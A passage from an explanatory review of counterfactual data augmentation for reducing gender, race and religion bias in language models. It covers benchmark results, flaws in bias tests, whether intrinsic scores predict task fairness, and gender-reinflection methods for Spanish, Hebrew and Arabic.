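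The improvement in language modelling may have little to do with counterfactuals. Finetuning on fluent text from a larger model could help a small model whether or not the text has swapped genders, and the experiment did not test sentences that were rephrased but not swapped. Context-CDA also needed 75 to 85 passes through the data before it began to outperform plain CDA on bias.

The results are hard to compare with earlier ones because the untreated models had different scores. For instance, GPT-2's language modelling score was 77.5 in this paper but 91.0 in Meade and colleagues' experiments. The paper nevertheless lists Self-Debias and SentenceDebias results that match Meade and colleagues' figures, with the two names swapped for GPT-2. The comparison between CDA and Context-CDA is more reliable because both started from the same model.

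### Balanced data, mixed results

Making a training text more balanced doesn't necessarily make a model less biased. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tested the balance of the text and the bias of the model separately in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. They started with Small Heap, 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other websites, and built a program that removes strongly stereotyped sentences and swaps words that refer to groups.

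To measure balance, they counted the words that refer to each group and calculated

imbalance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |the group's share − 1 ÷ number of groups|

Small Heap has 592,243 male words (71.6%) and 235,461 female words (28.4%). Each share is 21.6 percentage points from one half, so the imbalance is 0.216.

The researchers compared a simple swap with a careful one. The simple swap replaces words from the larger group in half of the relevant sentences. The careful swap skips sentences that seem to be about politics or history and changes only as many of the rest as necessary. It uses a language model to choose most of the replacement words and to check the grammar and facts of the result. One person judged 100 decisions from each method, counting a decision to leave a sentence alone as correct if a swap would have spoiled it.

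| Axis | Imbalance before | After simple swap | After careful swap | Correct decisions, simple | Correct decisions, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 0.080 | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 0.334 | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 0.378 | 6% | 46% |

For gender, the careful swap produced both better balance and better sentences. For age and religion, each method achieved only one of the two. The simple swap balanced the text, but its religion swaps were nearly always wrong. The careful swap rejected so many sentences that the imbalance barely changed.

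Görge and colleagues attribute the difference to how people use these words. English speakers routinely indicate gender through pronouns, even when it is irrelevant. They seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to the topic, so changing it is more likely to spoil the sentence.

They then finetuned three models on the text balanced for gender: Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the number gives the size in billions of parameters. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original parameters. They also finetuned each model on a similar amount of the original text, a comparison that most earlier experiments lack. These are the results for the largest model:

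| Test | Untreated | Original text | Simple swap | Careful swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | 64.1 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 62.5 |
| BBQ, gender, too little information (ideal 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| RedditBias, difference between groups (ideal 0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| HONEST, hurtful completions (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| HellaSwag, general ability (higher is better) | 60.0 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 |

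The careful swap did better than the untreated model on all four bias tests, but worse than finetuning on the original text on three of them. Across the three models, it beat the untreated model in nine of 12 comparisons but beat finetuning on the original text in only four. The loss in general ability also came from finetuning itself, since all three finetuned versions lost about the same amount.

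The swapped text had a clear effect in a simpler test. The researchers asked the models to complete sentences such as "The nurse is a ..." and counted male and female words. For occupations that people associate with men, the share of female words from Llama 3.1 8B was 21% before treatment, 20% after finetuning on the original text and 53% after the careful swap, which is almost balanced. For occupations associated with women, the share was 71% before treatment, 60% after finetuning on the original text and 74% after the careful swap.

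The swap had mainly turned men into women, so the model learned that engineers can be women but not that nurses can be men. Adding copies with swaps in both directions, as CDA normally does, might avoid this problem. Görge and colleagues also point out that the finetuning text had only 18.7 million tokens, which may be too few to change associations the models learned from far more text.

### Chat models

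Few researchers have tested CDA on models that people use as chatbots. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several debiasing methods on GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, but reported CDA results only for GPT-2 medium. CDA lowered that model's StereoSet score for gender from 65.6 to 63.3 and its scores for race and religion by less than a point. They say finetuning on counterfactuals takes a lot of resources, especially for large models.

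*Fairness Mediator* (2025) tested CDA on chat models, using LoRA and Wikipedia text. The paper's own method adjusts a model's internal calculations while it answers. On BBQ, it reduced the bias of LLaMA-2-Chat 7B by 84% when the text contained the answer and by 80% when it didn't. CDA came second, 21 and 38 points behind, so it reduced bias by about 63% and 42%.

This is the most encouraging result for CDA on a chat model, but the comparison did not include finetuning on unswapped text. In Görge and colleagues' experiment, such finetuning reduced the BBQ bias score of Llama 3.1 8B by 86% on questions that don't give enough information to answer. The models and settings differ, but an effect that large makes it hard to attribute CDA's 42% reduction to the swapped words.

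More often, researchers train current models on answers that contradict a stereotype. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) does this with instruction-tuned and reasoning models, using training examples from StereoSet. The method is related to CDA, but each example needs a stereotype that somebody has written down, so the results don't show whether swapping words in ordinary text would work.

The balance of the examples also matters. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) compared two ways of training Llama3-8B. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair to the other, reduced the bias more than finetuning on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped texts. But it kept lowering the StereoSet score, so it could overcorrect unless the researchers chose the settings carefully.

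These tests of CDA therefore cover only fairly small models. The largest is the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat, one of the four chat models in *Fairness Mediator*. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable and have had much more training after pretraining, so the results may not apply to them.

### Where the results repeat

Meade and colleagues and Xie and Lukasiewicz both trained the whole of BERT and GPT-2 on swapped Wikipedia text, starting from the same versions of the models. Their results show how far the effect of CDA repeats:

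| Model and axis | StereoSet, untreated | Meade and colleagues | Xie and Lukasiewicz | CrowS-Pairs, untreated | Meade and colleagues | Xie and Lukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 60.3 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| BERT, race | 57.0 | 56.7 | 57.7 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| BERT, religion | 59.7 | 58.5 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 60.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-2, gender | 62.7 | 64.0 | 61.9 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
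| GPT-2, race | 58.9 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-2, religion | 63.3 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 51.4 | 54.9 |

BERT's gender bias scores were the only ones that improved on both tests in both studies. They also improved in the Context-CDA experiments, and the smaller FairBERTa scored better on gender than a model given the same amount of training on unperturbed text. The most repeatable result is therefore a modest reduction in measured gender bias in masked models.

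In GPT-2, both studies found that CDA improved the score for race on StereoSet and slightly worsened it on CrowS-Pairs, while the reverse was true for religion. For religion in BERT, the studies' results conflict on both tests. None of the model comparisons cover age, because Görge and colleagues balanced a text for age but finetuned models only on the one balanced for gender.

In generative models, CDA has lowered gender bias scores more often than it has raised them, but the size of the effect varies a lot. On StereoSet, plain CDA changed the score of the small GPT-2 by +1.4 points in Meade and colleagues' experiment, −0.8 in Xie and Lukasiewicz's and −5.8 in the Context-CDA paper. None of these experiments included a comparison model given the same training on unswapped text. When Görge and colleagues added that comparison for newer models, most of CDA's advantage on the standard tests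 disappeared.

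## Does a lower bias score mean a less biased model?

A lower score on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet or SEAT is only weak evidence that a model will treat people more fairly. Many of the test sentences are faulty, and a model's associations often don't predict how it behaves in a task. Testing the model on the task itself gives better evidence, provided that the correct answer should stay the same when the group changes.

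### Faulty test sentences

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited four tests made of paired sentences: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and the similar Winogender. They drew up a list of faults and checked 100 random items from each of the first three tests, and all 120 from Winogender, against it.

| Test | No faults | No faults except basic errors |
|---|---|---|
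| StereoSet, choosing a word | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, harder type | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, easier type | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic errors include bad spelling and pairs that differ in more than one way. Correcting every basic error would still leave 93% of the CrowS-Pairs sample with other faults.

The paper's title comes from a StereoSet item that is supposed to test for racial bias. In the first sentence, the speaker likes "Norweigan" salmon, and the model then chooses between an exchange student who stars in art shows and one who stars in the football team. The item misspells "Norwegian", treats a nationality as a race, and uses it to describe salmon rather than people. Neither continuation is related to the first sentence.

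Some faulty test items mostly add noise, but others push the score in one direction. One CrowS-Pairs item has two versions, in which Vince was either "poor" or "rich", "so he had very little money". Only "poor" makes sense, yet a model that prefers it gets a higher bias score. Suppose 10 pairs in 100 were like this. A model that understood them and had no preference in the other 90 would choose the stereotype in all 10 and in 45 of the others, giving it a score of 55. If debiasing then lowered its score to 50, the model might have become worse at understanding sentences rather than less biased.

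Blodgett and colleagues point out that neither CrowS-Pairs nor StereoSet clearly justifies 50 as the ideal score. An even split would be a bad result for some pairs, such as the StereoSet item that offers "save" and "kill" as things to do to the children of Ethiopia.

Under the audit's strict standard, a single inconsistent capital letter could count as a fault. When Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers check examples from both datasets, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62% of the StereoSet examples. Faults also matter less when researchers test a model on the same pairs before and after debiasing, because random noise is more likely to hide a real improvement than to create a false one. This argument works for large changes, but it is less convincing for the one to four points by which counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) typically lowered BERT's gender scores, since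 faults like the one in the Vince item are not random.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes an attempt to clean up both datasets using the audit's guidelines, but Meade and colleagues had already run their comparisons on the originals, as had Xie and Lukasiewicz. WinoBias did better in the audit, although most of its items also had faults. Zhao and colleagues' large improvement on WinoBias is therefore more trustworthy than a small change on CrowS-Pairs.

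### Do associations predict behaviour?

Intrinsic tests are useful to developers mainly if weaker associations lead to fairer behaviour. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether they do, using word2vec and fastText word vectors. They made the vectors more or less biased, either by removing some sentences from the training text or by editing the finished vectors. For example, they moved "she" closer to or further from "housekeeper".

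After each change, they measured the vectors' bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They then used the vectors to train a coreference system or a hate speech detector and measured how much its accuracy differed between groups. If WEAT predicted bias in the trained system, the two measurements would rise and fall together.

Across hundreds of trained models, a lower WEAT score reliably went with less bias in the task only for coreference with word2vec, where the correlation was moderate. With fastText, there was no significant correlation. For English hate speech detection, a lower WEAT score went with a smaller gap in the share of hate speech detected when the researchers edited the vectors after training, but with a larger gap when they changed the training text. CDA may have the same problem because it also changes the training text, although it adds swapped sentences instead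 of removing existing ones.

Part of the problem may be that the tests covered different words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using WEAT word lists taken from the task tests. The correlation with WinoBias was now moderate to high, but there was still little or none with hate speech detection. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias.

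*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) found similar problems in models like BERT. SEAT turns words into sentences using bland templates, and if these were neutral, the choice of template shouldn't matter. To test this, the researchers made 20 random sets of professions and measured the gender bias of each set with different templates. Many of the templates ranked the sets differently. The results for "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" were even slightly negatively correlated. This casts doubt on one of the better results for perturbed pretraining, FairBERTa's improvement on WEAT/SEAT.

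Delobelle and colleagues also finetuned five models to identify professions from the Bias-in-Bios biographies and compared the resulting gender gaps with the models' intrinsic bias scores. Some intrinsic measures correlated strongly with the gaps, while others, including CrowS-Pairs, correlated less. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the experiment is too small to establish which measures work. They recommend testing models on the tasks they will perform.

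A strong correlation can also be misleading if both measurements use the same data. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* reported an intrinsic measure that closely tracked behaviour in tasks. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison but measured intrinsic bias on a different dataset, WinoBias. The r² was then only 0.025, so the intrinsic score accounted for 2.5% of the variation in behaviour.

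### Does debiasing survive finetuning?

Even if intrinsic scores are poor predictors, debiasing a model once could still make systems built from it fairer. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this with RoBERTa in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They finetuned the model on one dataset while reducing its bias, then finetuned it again on another dataset without further debiasing.

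They used two methods, neither of which involves counterfactuals. One penalises the model when removing a group word changes its prediction. The other trains a second classifier to predict the group from the model's vectors, and trains the model to prevent this. The table shows results on the second dataset, from the better method where they tried both.

| Second task and test | No first stage | First stage without debiasing | First stage with debiasing |
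|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab: harmless news sentences passed (higher is better) | 72.1% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Hate speech on Stormfront: harmless news sentences passed (higher is better) | 73.1% | 77.0% | 81.2% |
| Toxicity: tweets in African-American English passed (higher is better) | 78.8% | 79.0% | 81.2% |
| Coreference: gap on WinoBias (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

The news sentences all mention a group, such as Muslims, and none is hateful. In all three detection tasks, the debiased model flagged fewer harmless texts than either of the other models. The results varied a lot between runs for Gab, but less for Stormfront and the tweets. In coreference, the first stage increased the bias and debiasing reversed only part of the increase, so the developer would have done better to skip the first stage.

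These results show that the effects of debiasing can survive further training, but they don't show that CrowS-Pairs or SEAT scores predict bias in tasks. Jin and colleagues measured bias in tasks throughout and did not check whether an intrinsic score would have predicted which models improved.

### Evidence from generative models

Developers often adapt generative models by writing a prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so its biases may carry over more directly. *Bias after Prompting* measured how much more often four models chose an occupation when a WinoBias sentence contained "he" than when it contained "she". It measured this using both the models' next-word probabilities and their answers to multiple-choice questions. Across occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 in every model. In similar tests on BBQ questions, the correlation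 was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

The correlations are high partly because the researchers used the same sentences and the same bias measure on both sides of the comparison. A correlation also describes the pattern of the bias, not its size. The average bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when it answered questions, even though its bias was still in the same direction for the same occupations.

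Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, went further and tested the effect of changing the bias. They asked three models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. They trained the models to give both answers similar probabilities, using a penalty much like the one in counterfactual logit pairing. They then finetuned the models to predict people's income, employment or credit risk from personal records.

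The debiased models had smaller gender gaps in 23 of 27 comparisons, but they often improved much less on the tasks than on the intrinsic scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average difference between the two answers' probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06, but the gap between the shares of men and women the model classified as high earners fell only from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points.

Applying CDA to the income records instead, by adding copies with the gender reversed, left Llama's gap at 30.8 points. In Phi-3 Mini, CDA reduced the gap from 34.2 to 30.9 points, while the method Arzaghi and colleagues proposed reduced it to 33.1. Their method gave more consistent improvements overall, but neither was better in every case.

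Their experiment also shows that a bias score can fall too far. A simpler method, which trained Gemma 2 against the stereotyped answers without the penalty, lowered its preference for them from 81% to 0%, meaning that it chose the opposite answer every time. A developer who measured only how often the model chose the stereotype would have mistaken this overcorrection for success.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that a model can strongly associate surnames with social status with almost no effect on its decisions. The study gave eight recent models Chilean surnames and asked them to estimate each person's chances of having attended a prestigious university or school. Seven models gave significantly higher estimates for surnames typical of the elite than for common ones. The models then scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs,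 university places, fellowships and legal aid. In five models, any effect of the surname was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, a difference of 62 percentage points, but its decisions hardly changed with the surname.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. With so few models, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible. The applications were also artificial and contained clear evidence about each applicant's merits. BBQ showed that models rely more on stereotypes when such evidence is missing.

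Different tests of behaviour can also give different results for the same model. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, turned BBQ's questions into story openings and had ten models continue them. The results were inconsistent with the same models' multiple-choice answers. A developer whose product writes stories therefore can't rely on a good BBQ score.

### When the group should matter

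The correct answer sometimes depends on the group, but perturbation methods and many bias tests assume that a model should respond in the same way whichever group is mentioned. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of compulsory military service in the United States, which applies to men but not to women. They also argue that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist, because it draws on a stereotype.

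Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise differences like these. They distinguish questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as which insult is more harmful. Their results for ten models suggest that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences.

CDA could cause this problem directly. If a training text says that men must register for the draft, a program that swaps every group word adds a sentence saying that women must. The model is then trained on the true and false statements equally often. The same thing happens with history and biography, where swapping turns Queen Victoria into King Victor.

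How much this harms a model's knowledge is less clear. In Xie and Lukasiewicz's experiments, training on swapped text made BERT worse at recalling facts but made GPT-2 better. The harm also depends on the swapping program. Lu and colleagues' exception for named people protects many facts about individuals, but it can't protect a general rule such as the one about the draft.

Models that treat groups the same when a difference matters may still have learned that difference. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that they default to equal treatment because it is easier than working out whether a difference matters. Prompting them to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved their answers on four benchmarks. But this can only help if the model has learned those differences, which is a reason not to swap group terms in factual text.

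### Counterfactuals in hate speech detection

In hate speech detection, the group is often part of what makes a text hateful. Some researchers therefore create counterfactuals by changing as little of the text as possible to reverse its label, for instance by editing a sexist tweet until it is no longer sexist. CDA swaps the group word but keeps the label, so the classifier learns to ignore that word. If changing the group word reverses the label, the classifier instead learns to pay more attention to it.

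Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested the side effects. They trained classifiers either on original texts alone or on a mixture of originals and label-changing counterfactuals. They then tested them on two new sets of texts: social media posts containing group words, and HateCheck, a collection of deliberately difficult examples. These are the results for BERT, with the figure for original data first and the figure for the mixture second:

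| Task and test | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.49 → 0.53 |
| Hate speech, posts | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 0.67 → 0.88 |

The counterfactuals improved F1 in every case, so the classifiers became better overall at handling unfamiliar texts. But in three of the four cases the classifiers also flagged more harmless texts, and a simpler type of classifier did so in all four. These false alarms may harm the people moderation is meant to protect, since a post in which a woman describes the sexism she has faced is likely to contain gender words.

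Part of the increase may have come from the classifiers flagging more posts of every kind. BERT had missed 64% of the sexist posts before, and a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Sen and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of edits suggests that the group words also matter. On HateCheck, classifiers trained only on edits to group words had the highest rate of false alarms, and those trained on a mixture of edits did better.

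The one exception in the table is consistent with this. The hate speech classifier that improved on HateCheck was trained on many edits to emotional words, and it now correctly classifies sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. Developers can therefore reduce the side effect by varying the edits, so that the group word isn't always the difference between hateful and harmless texts.

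Keeping the label fixed has the opposite risk, as when Garg and colleagues' strongest version of logit pairing missed more toxic comments.

### Which tasks call for equal answers?

Requiring the same answer for every group makes sense when someone could do the task correctly without knowing the person's group. The table shows how this rule applies to the main tasks in the experiments.

| Task | Should the answer stay the same? |
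|---|---|
| Rating how positive a review is | Yes. The praise or criticism doesn't depend on who receives it. |
| Scoring applicants with the same qualifications | Yes, unless the rules of the scheme make the group relevant. |
| Matching a pronoun to an occupation | The pronoun's gender shouldn't affect the choice. A word such as "mother" in the same sentence can be a legitimate clue. |
| Deciding whether one text implies another | Yes, if the swap is consistent in both texts. |
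| Detecting hate speech | It depends on the definition, and on whether the insult still works after the swap. |
| Answering questions about law or history | Often not, as with the military draft. |
| Writing an answer for a user | The quality should stay the same, but pronouns and relevant facts may change. |

The income predictions in Arzaghi and colleagues' experiment are harder to classify. The records contain a real difference between men's and women's incomes, so an accurate model will label more men as high earners. That may be acceptable in a description of past incomes, but a bank that used the predictions to decide on loans would repeat that inequality in its lending. The right target for the bias score depends on what the bank does with the predictions, which no test of the model alone can measure.

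## Why does word swapping fail in languages with grammatical gender, and what repairs it?

Word swapping fails in languages such as Spanish because changing the gender of one noun often requires changing other words in the sentence too. The English form of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes only the words on its list, so in Spanish it produces many ungrammatical training sentences. A program that also corrects the surrounding words avoids many of these errors, and in an experiment in four languages, it made language models less stereotyped. Most of the later rewriting programs described below correct finished text instead of training a fairer model.

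### One noun, four changes

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, use the Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto", which means "The German engineer is very skilled". If the engineer becomes a woman, four of the six words change:

| Original | Type of word | New form |
|---|---|---|
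| El | Article | La |
| ingeniero | Noun | ingeniera |
| alemán | Adjective | alemana |
| es | Verb | es |
| muy | Adverb | muy |
| experto | Adjective | experta |

In languages with gender agreement, articles, adjectives or verbs change form with the gender of a noun. A word list that pairs "ingeniero" with "ingeniera" would produce "El ingeniera alemán es muy experto", in which the article and both adjectives are wrong because they are still masculine.

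Adding "el" and "la" to the list wouldn't solve the problem. If the engineer in a sentence drives a car, the program would also turn "el coche" (the car) into "la coche", which is wrong because "coche" is always masculine. The program has to identify which words belong to the noun it is changing.

The words that change also depend on the language. In Spanish, "the engineer wrote" is "el ingeniero escribió" or "la ingeniera escribió", so the article changes with the noun but the verb stays the same. In Hebrew, it is "ha-mehandes katav" or "ha-mehandeset katva", so the verb changes instead of the article.

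### The four-step repair

Zmigrod and colleagues wrote a program that changes a noun's gender and then works out what else has to change. It has four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence. The program finds each word's dictionary form, part of speech and grammatical tags, such as "masculine, singular". It also builds a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it belongs to. For example, it links "alemán" to "ingeniero".
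2. Intervene on one noun by changing its tag from masculine to feminine, or the reverse.
3. Infer which tags on the other words must change as a result.
4. Reinflect the words to fit their new tags, so that "experto" becomes "experta".

Existing tools could do most of this, and the new part was the third step. It uses a Markov random field, a model that scores a whole combination of tags by multiplying the scores of its small parts:

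Pr(m | T, p) ∝ the product, over all links (i, j, ℓ) in T, of φᵢ(mᵢ) × ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

Here m is the sequence of tags, T is the dependency tree and p is the list of parts of speech. Each link in T joins word i to word j and has a label ℓ, such as "adjective describing a noun". The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

The factor ψ is high if the tags of two linked words agree and low if they don't. The model learns these values from sentences whose grammar people have labelled. It doesn't need examples of sentences rewritten from one gender to the other, which did not exist for this task.

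The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals α, a number greater than 1, if a word keeps its original tag, and 1 if the tag changes. If α were extremely large, only the noun chosen in the second step would change. Zmigrod and colleagues, who call α the strength parameter, set its logarithm to 1, which makes α about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural.

Suppose ψ is 10 when an adjective agrees with its noun and 1 when it doesn't, and the program has just made "ingeniero" feminine. Leaving "alemán" masculine scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, and making it feminine scores 1 × 10 = 10. The model therefore gives the feminine form a probability of 10 ÷ (2.7 + 10), or about 79%.

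Checking every combination of tags would take too long. The test sentences had 37 words on average, and even with only two possible tags per word, a sentence of that length would have about 137 billion combinations. The program instead uses belief propagation, which starts at the ends of the tree's branches. For each possible tag of a word, it calculates the best score the words below can reach, then uses that result for the next word up. It calculates each branch only once, so a few hundred small calculations are enough. The result is exact as long as the links between words have no loops.

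### How accurate is the repair?

No collection of correctly converted sentences existed, so native speakers converted 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. Zmigrod and colleagues compared their program with fixed rules, such as "adjectives and articles agree with their noun". The scores in the table exclude the noun that the program changed deliberately. Precision is the share of the program's tag changes that were right, and recall is the share of the necessary changes that it made. F1 combines the two.

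| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, fixed rules | 97.0% | 51.5% | 67.2% | 86.3% |
| Spanish, random field | 92.7% | 74.0% | 82.3% | 89.5% |
| Hebrew, fixed rules | 89.0% | 40.1% | 55.3% | 83.6% |
| Hebrew, random field | 87.1% | 62.4% | 72.7% | 86.8% |

The last column makes the program look better than it is because most words don't need to change. Even the fixed rules got 86% of Spanish forms right while missing almost half of the necessary changes. Recall is more informative because it counts only the words that should change. The random field still left about a quarter of those words in the wrong gender in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. A more complicated version, which used a small neural network to compute ψ, did no better.

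### What naive swapping teaches a model

Zmigrod and colleagues then tested whether the rewritten sentences made language models less stereotyped. They took a million Wikipedia sentences in each of Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. Between 7% and 20% of the sentences contained a noun from their list of words for people, and the program added converted copies of these sentences. If a sentence had several such nouns, the program made a copy for every combination of genders.

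For each language, they trained one small model on the original text, one on text with naive word swaps, and one on text from the four-step program. They compared how likely each model was to begin a sentence with the masculine and feminine forms of phrases such as "the good engineer". The stereotyping score is the difference between the two log probabilities, so zero means that both forms are equally likely.

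The four-step program reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, with a range from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Naive swapping also reduced stereotyping, but only in some languages.

The probabilities for "the good engineer" in Spanish show what each method did. Values closer to zero mean that a phrase is more likely.

| Phrase | Original text | Naive swap | Four-step program |
|---|---|---|---|
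| El ingeniero bueno (correct) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena (correct) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (wrong) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| La ingeniero buena (wrong) | −33.2 | −32.8 | −33.6 |

The gap in log probability between the two correct phrases is 3.7 with the original text (−27.6 versus −31.3) and 2.0 with the four-step program. If these are natural logarithms, the male engineer went from about 40 times as likely as the female one to about 7 times as likely. For naive swapping, the paper reports a gap of 6.2, but the probabilities it lists give 3.8, so the swap left this gap almost unchanged.

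After the naive swap, the incorrect "el ingeniera bueno" became the most likely of the four phrases, ahead of the correct masculine one. If a text mentions "el ingeniero" 80 times and "la ingeniera" 20 times, swapping only the nouns adds 80 copies with "el ingeniera" and 20 with "la ingeniero". "Ingeniera" then occurs 100 times, 80 of them after "el". The model learns this error, while the correct "la ingeniera" is no more common than before. The four-step program would ideally produce 100 mentions each of "el ingeniero" and "la ingeniera".

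A bias score alone might not reveal the damage. These are the gaps for "engineer" with all four adjectives in the test, calculated from the probabilities that Zmigrod and colleagues list:

| Adjective | Original text | Naive swap | Four-step program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Bad | 0.6 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Smart | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Beautiful | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

For "smart" and "beautiful", naive swapping reduced the gap slightly more than the four-step program did. But the model trained on naive swaps assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "El ingeniera inteligente" than to either correct version. A developer who compared only the gaps for these two adjectives would choose naive swapping and miss this error.

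Zmigrod and colleagues therefore also measured grammaticality, by subtracting the log probability of an ungrammatical phrase from that of its grammatical counterpart. For "the good engineer", the average difference was 3.25 with the original text, 0.25 after naive swapping and 4.05 with the four-step program. Grammaticality fell in Hebrew, which fits the program's lower accuracy in that language, so the abstract's claim that stereotyping was reduced "without any sacrifice to grammaticality" is true only on average.

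The evidence has other limits. The models were small recurrent networks, an older design than those behind today's chatbots, and the test used only four adjectives in one sentence pattern. The test also mistakenly uses "El ingeniero mal" for "the bad engineer", where correct Spanish would be "malo". This probably made the masculine phrase look less likely than it should have, so the small gap for "bad" is hard to interpret.

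### Where the repair breaks down

The program handles nouns joined by "and" especially poorly. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), both nouns describe the same man, so if "ingeniero" becomes feminine, "escritor" should become "escritora". But two joined nouns usually don't have to agree, as in "a king and a queen", so the agreement factor does little to favor changing the second one. If ψ is 1 whether or not the nouns agree, keeping "escritor" scores 2.7 and changing it scores 1, so the word probably stays masculine.

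To get this right, the program would need coreference information showing that both nouns refer to the same man. Zmigrod and colleagues left this information out because the extra links would create loops in the tree, and belief propagation would no longer give exact results. For the same reason, the Spanish version fails to convert nouns that modify another noun or serve as a verb's indirect object.

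Some words refer to a person in one sentence and to something else in another. The noun "alemán" can mean a German man or the German language, so the program might change "learning alemán" to "learning alemana". The random field can't prevent this because it uses only grammatical labels, not the words themselves.

The program also converts only between masculine and feminine, so it can't produce text about people who are neither men nor women.

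### Arabic: when the right answer depends on the user

Research on Arabic began with a different problem, translating from English. English speakers can say "I am a doctor" or "I am a nurse" without revealing their gender, but Arabic uses different nouns for men and women. A program that gives only one translation has to assign a gender, and it often makes the doctor male and the nurse female.

Habash, Bouamor and Chung (2019), in *Automatic Gender Identification and Reinflection in Arabic*, argue that balancing the training data can't stop a translation program from giving some users the wrong gender, because even an unbiased model would do so if it produced only one translation. They therefore left the translation program unchanged and added a second program that offers a masculine and a feminine version of each translation.

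The researchers built a set of Arabic film subtitles, paired with English, in which someone says "I", "me" or "my". Four native speakers labelled 11,240 usable sentences and rewrote the gendered ones for the opposite gender. About 91% didn't reveal the speaker's gender, partly because Arabic first-person verbs have the same form for men and women. Of the rest, 636 were masculine and 362 feminine. The researchers added the rewritten sentences to balance the set, then ran the matching English sentences through Google Translate. Among the translations that revealed a gender, masculine ones outnumbered feminine ones by about ten to one.

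The rewriter works like a translation system, converting text from one gender to the other letter by letter. On Google Translate's output, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human version, from 11.2 to 12.1 for female speakers and from 11.9 to 12.5 for male speakers. The scores are low mostly because the translations differed from the human versions in many other ways.

Changing a word's gender in Arabic can take more than adding an ending. "Amir" (prince) becomes "amira" (princess), but "ahmar" (red) becomes "hamra", and "akh" (brother) is replaced by a different word, "ukht" (sister). The usual feminine ending also appears on some masculine words, such as the word for "caliph". Arabic writers normally leave out short vowels, so "you wrote" looks the same whether addressed to a man or a woman.

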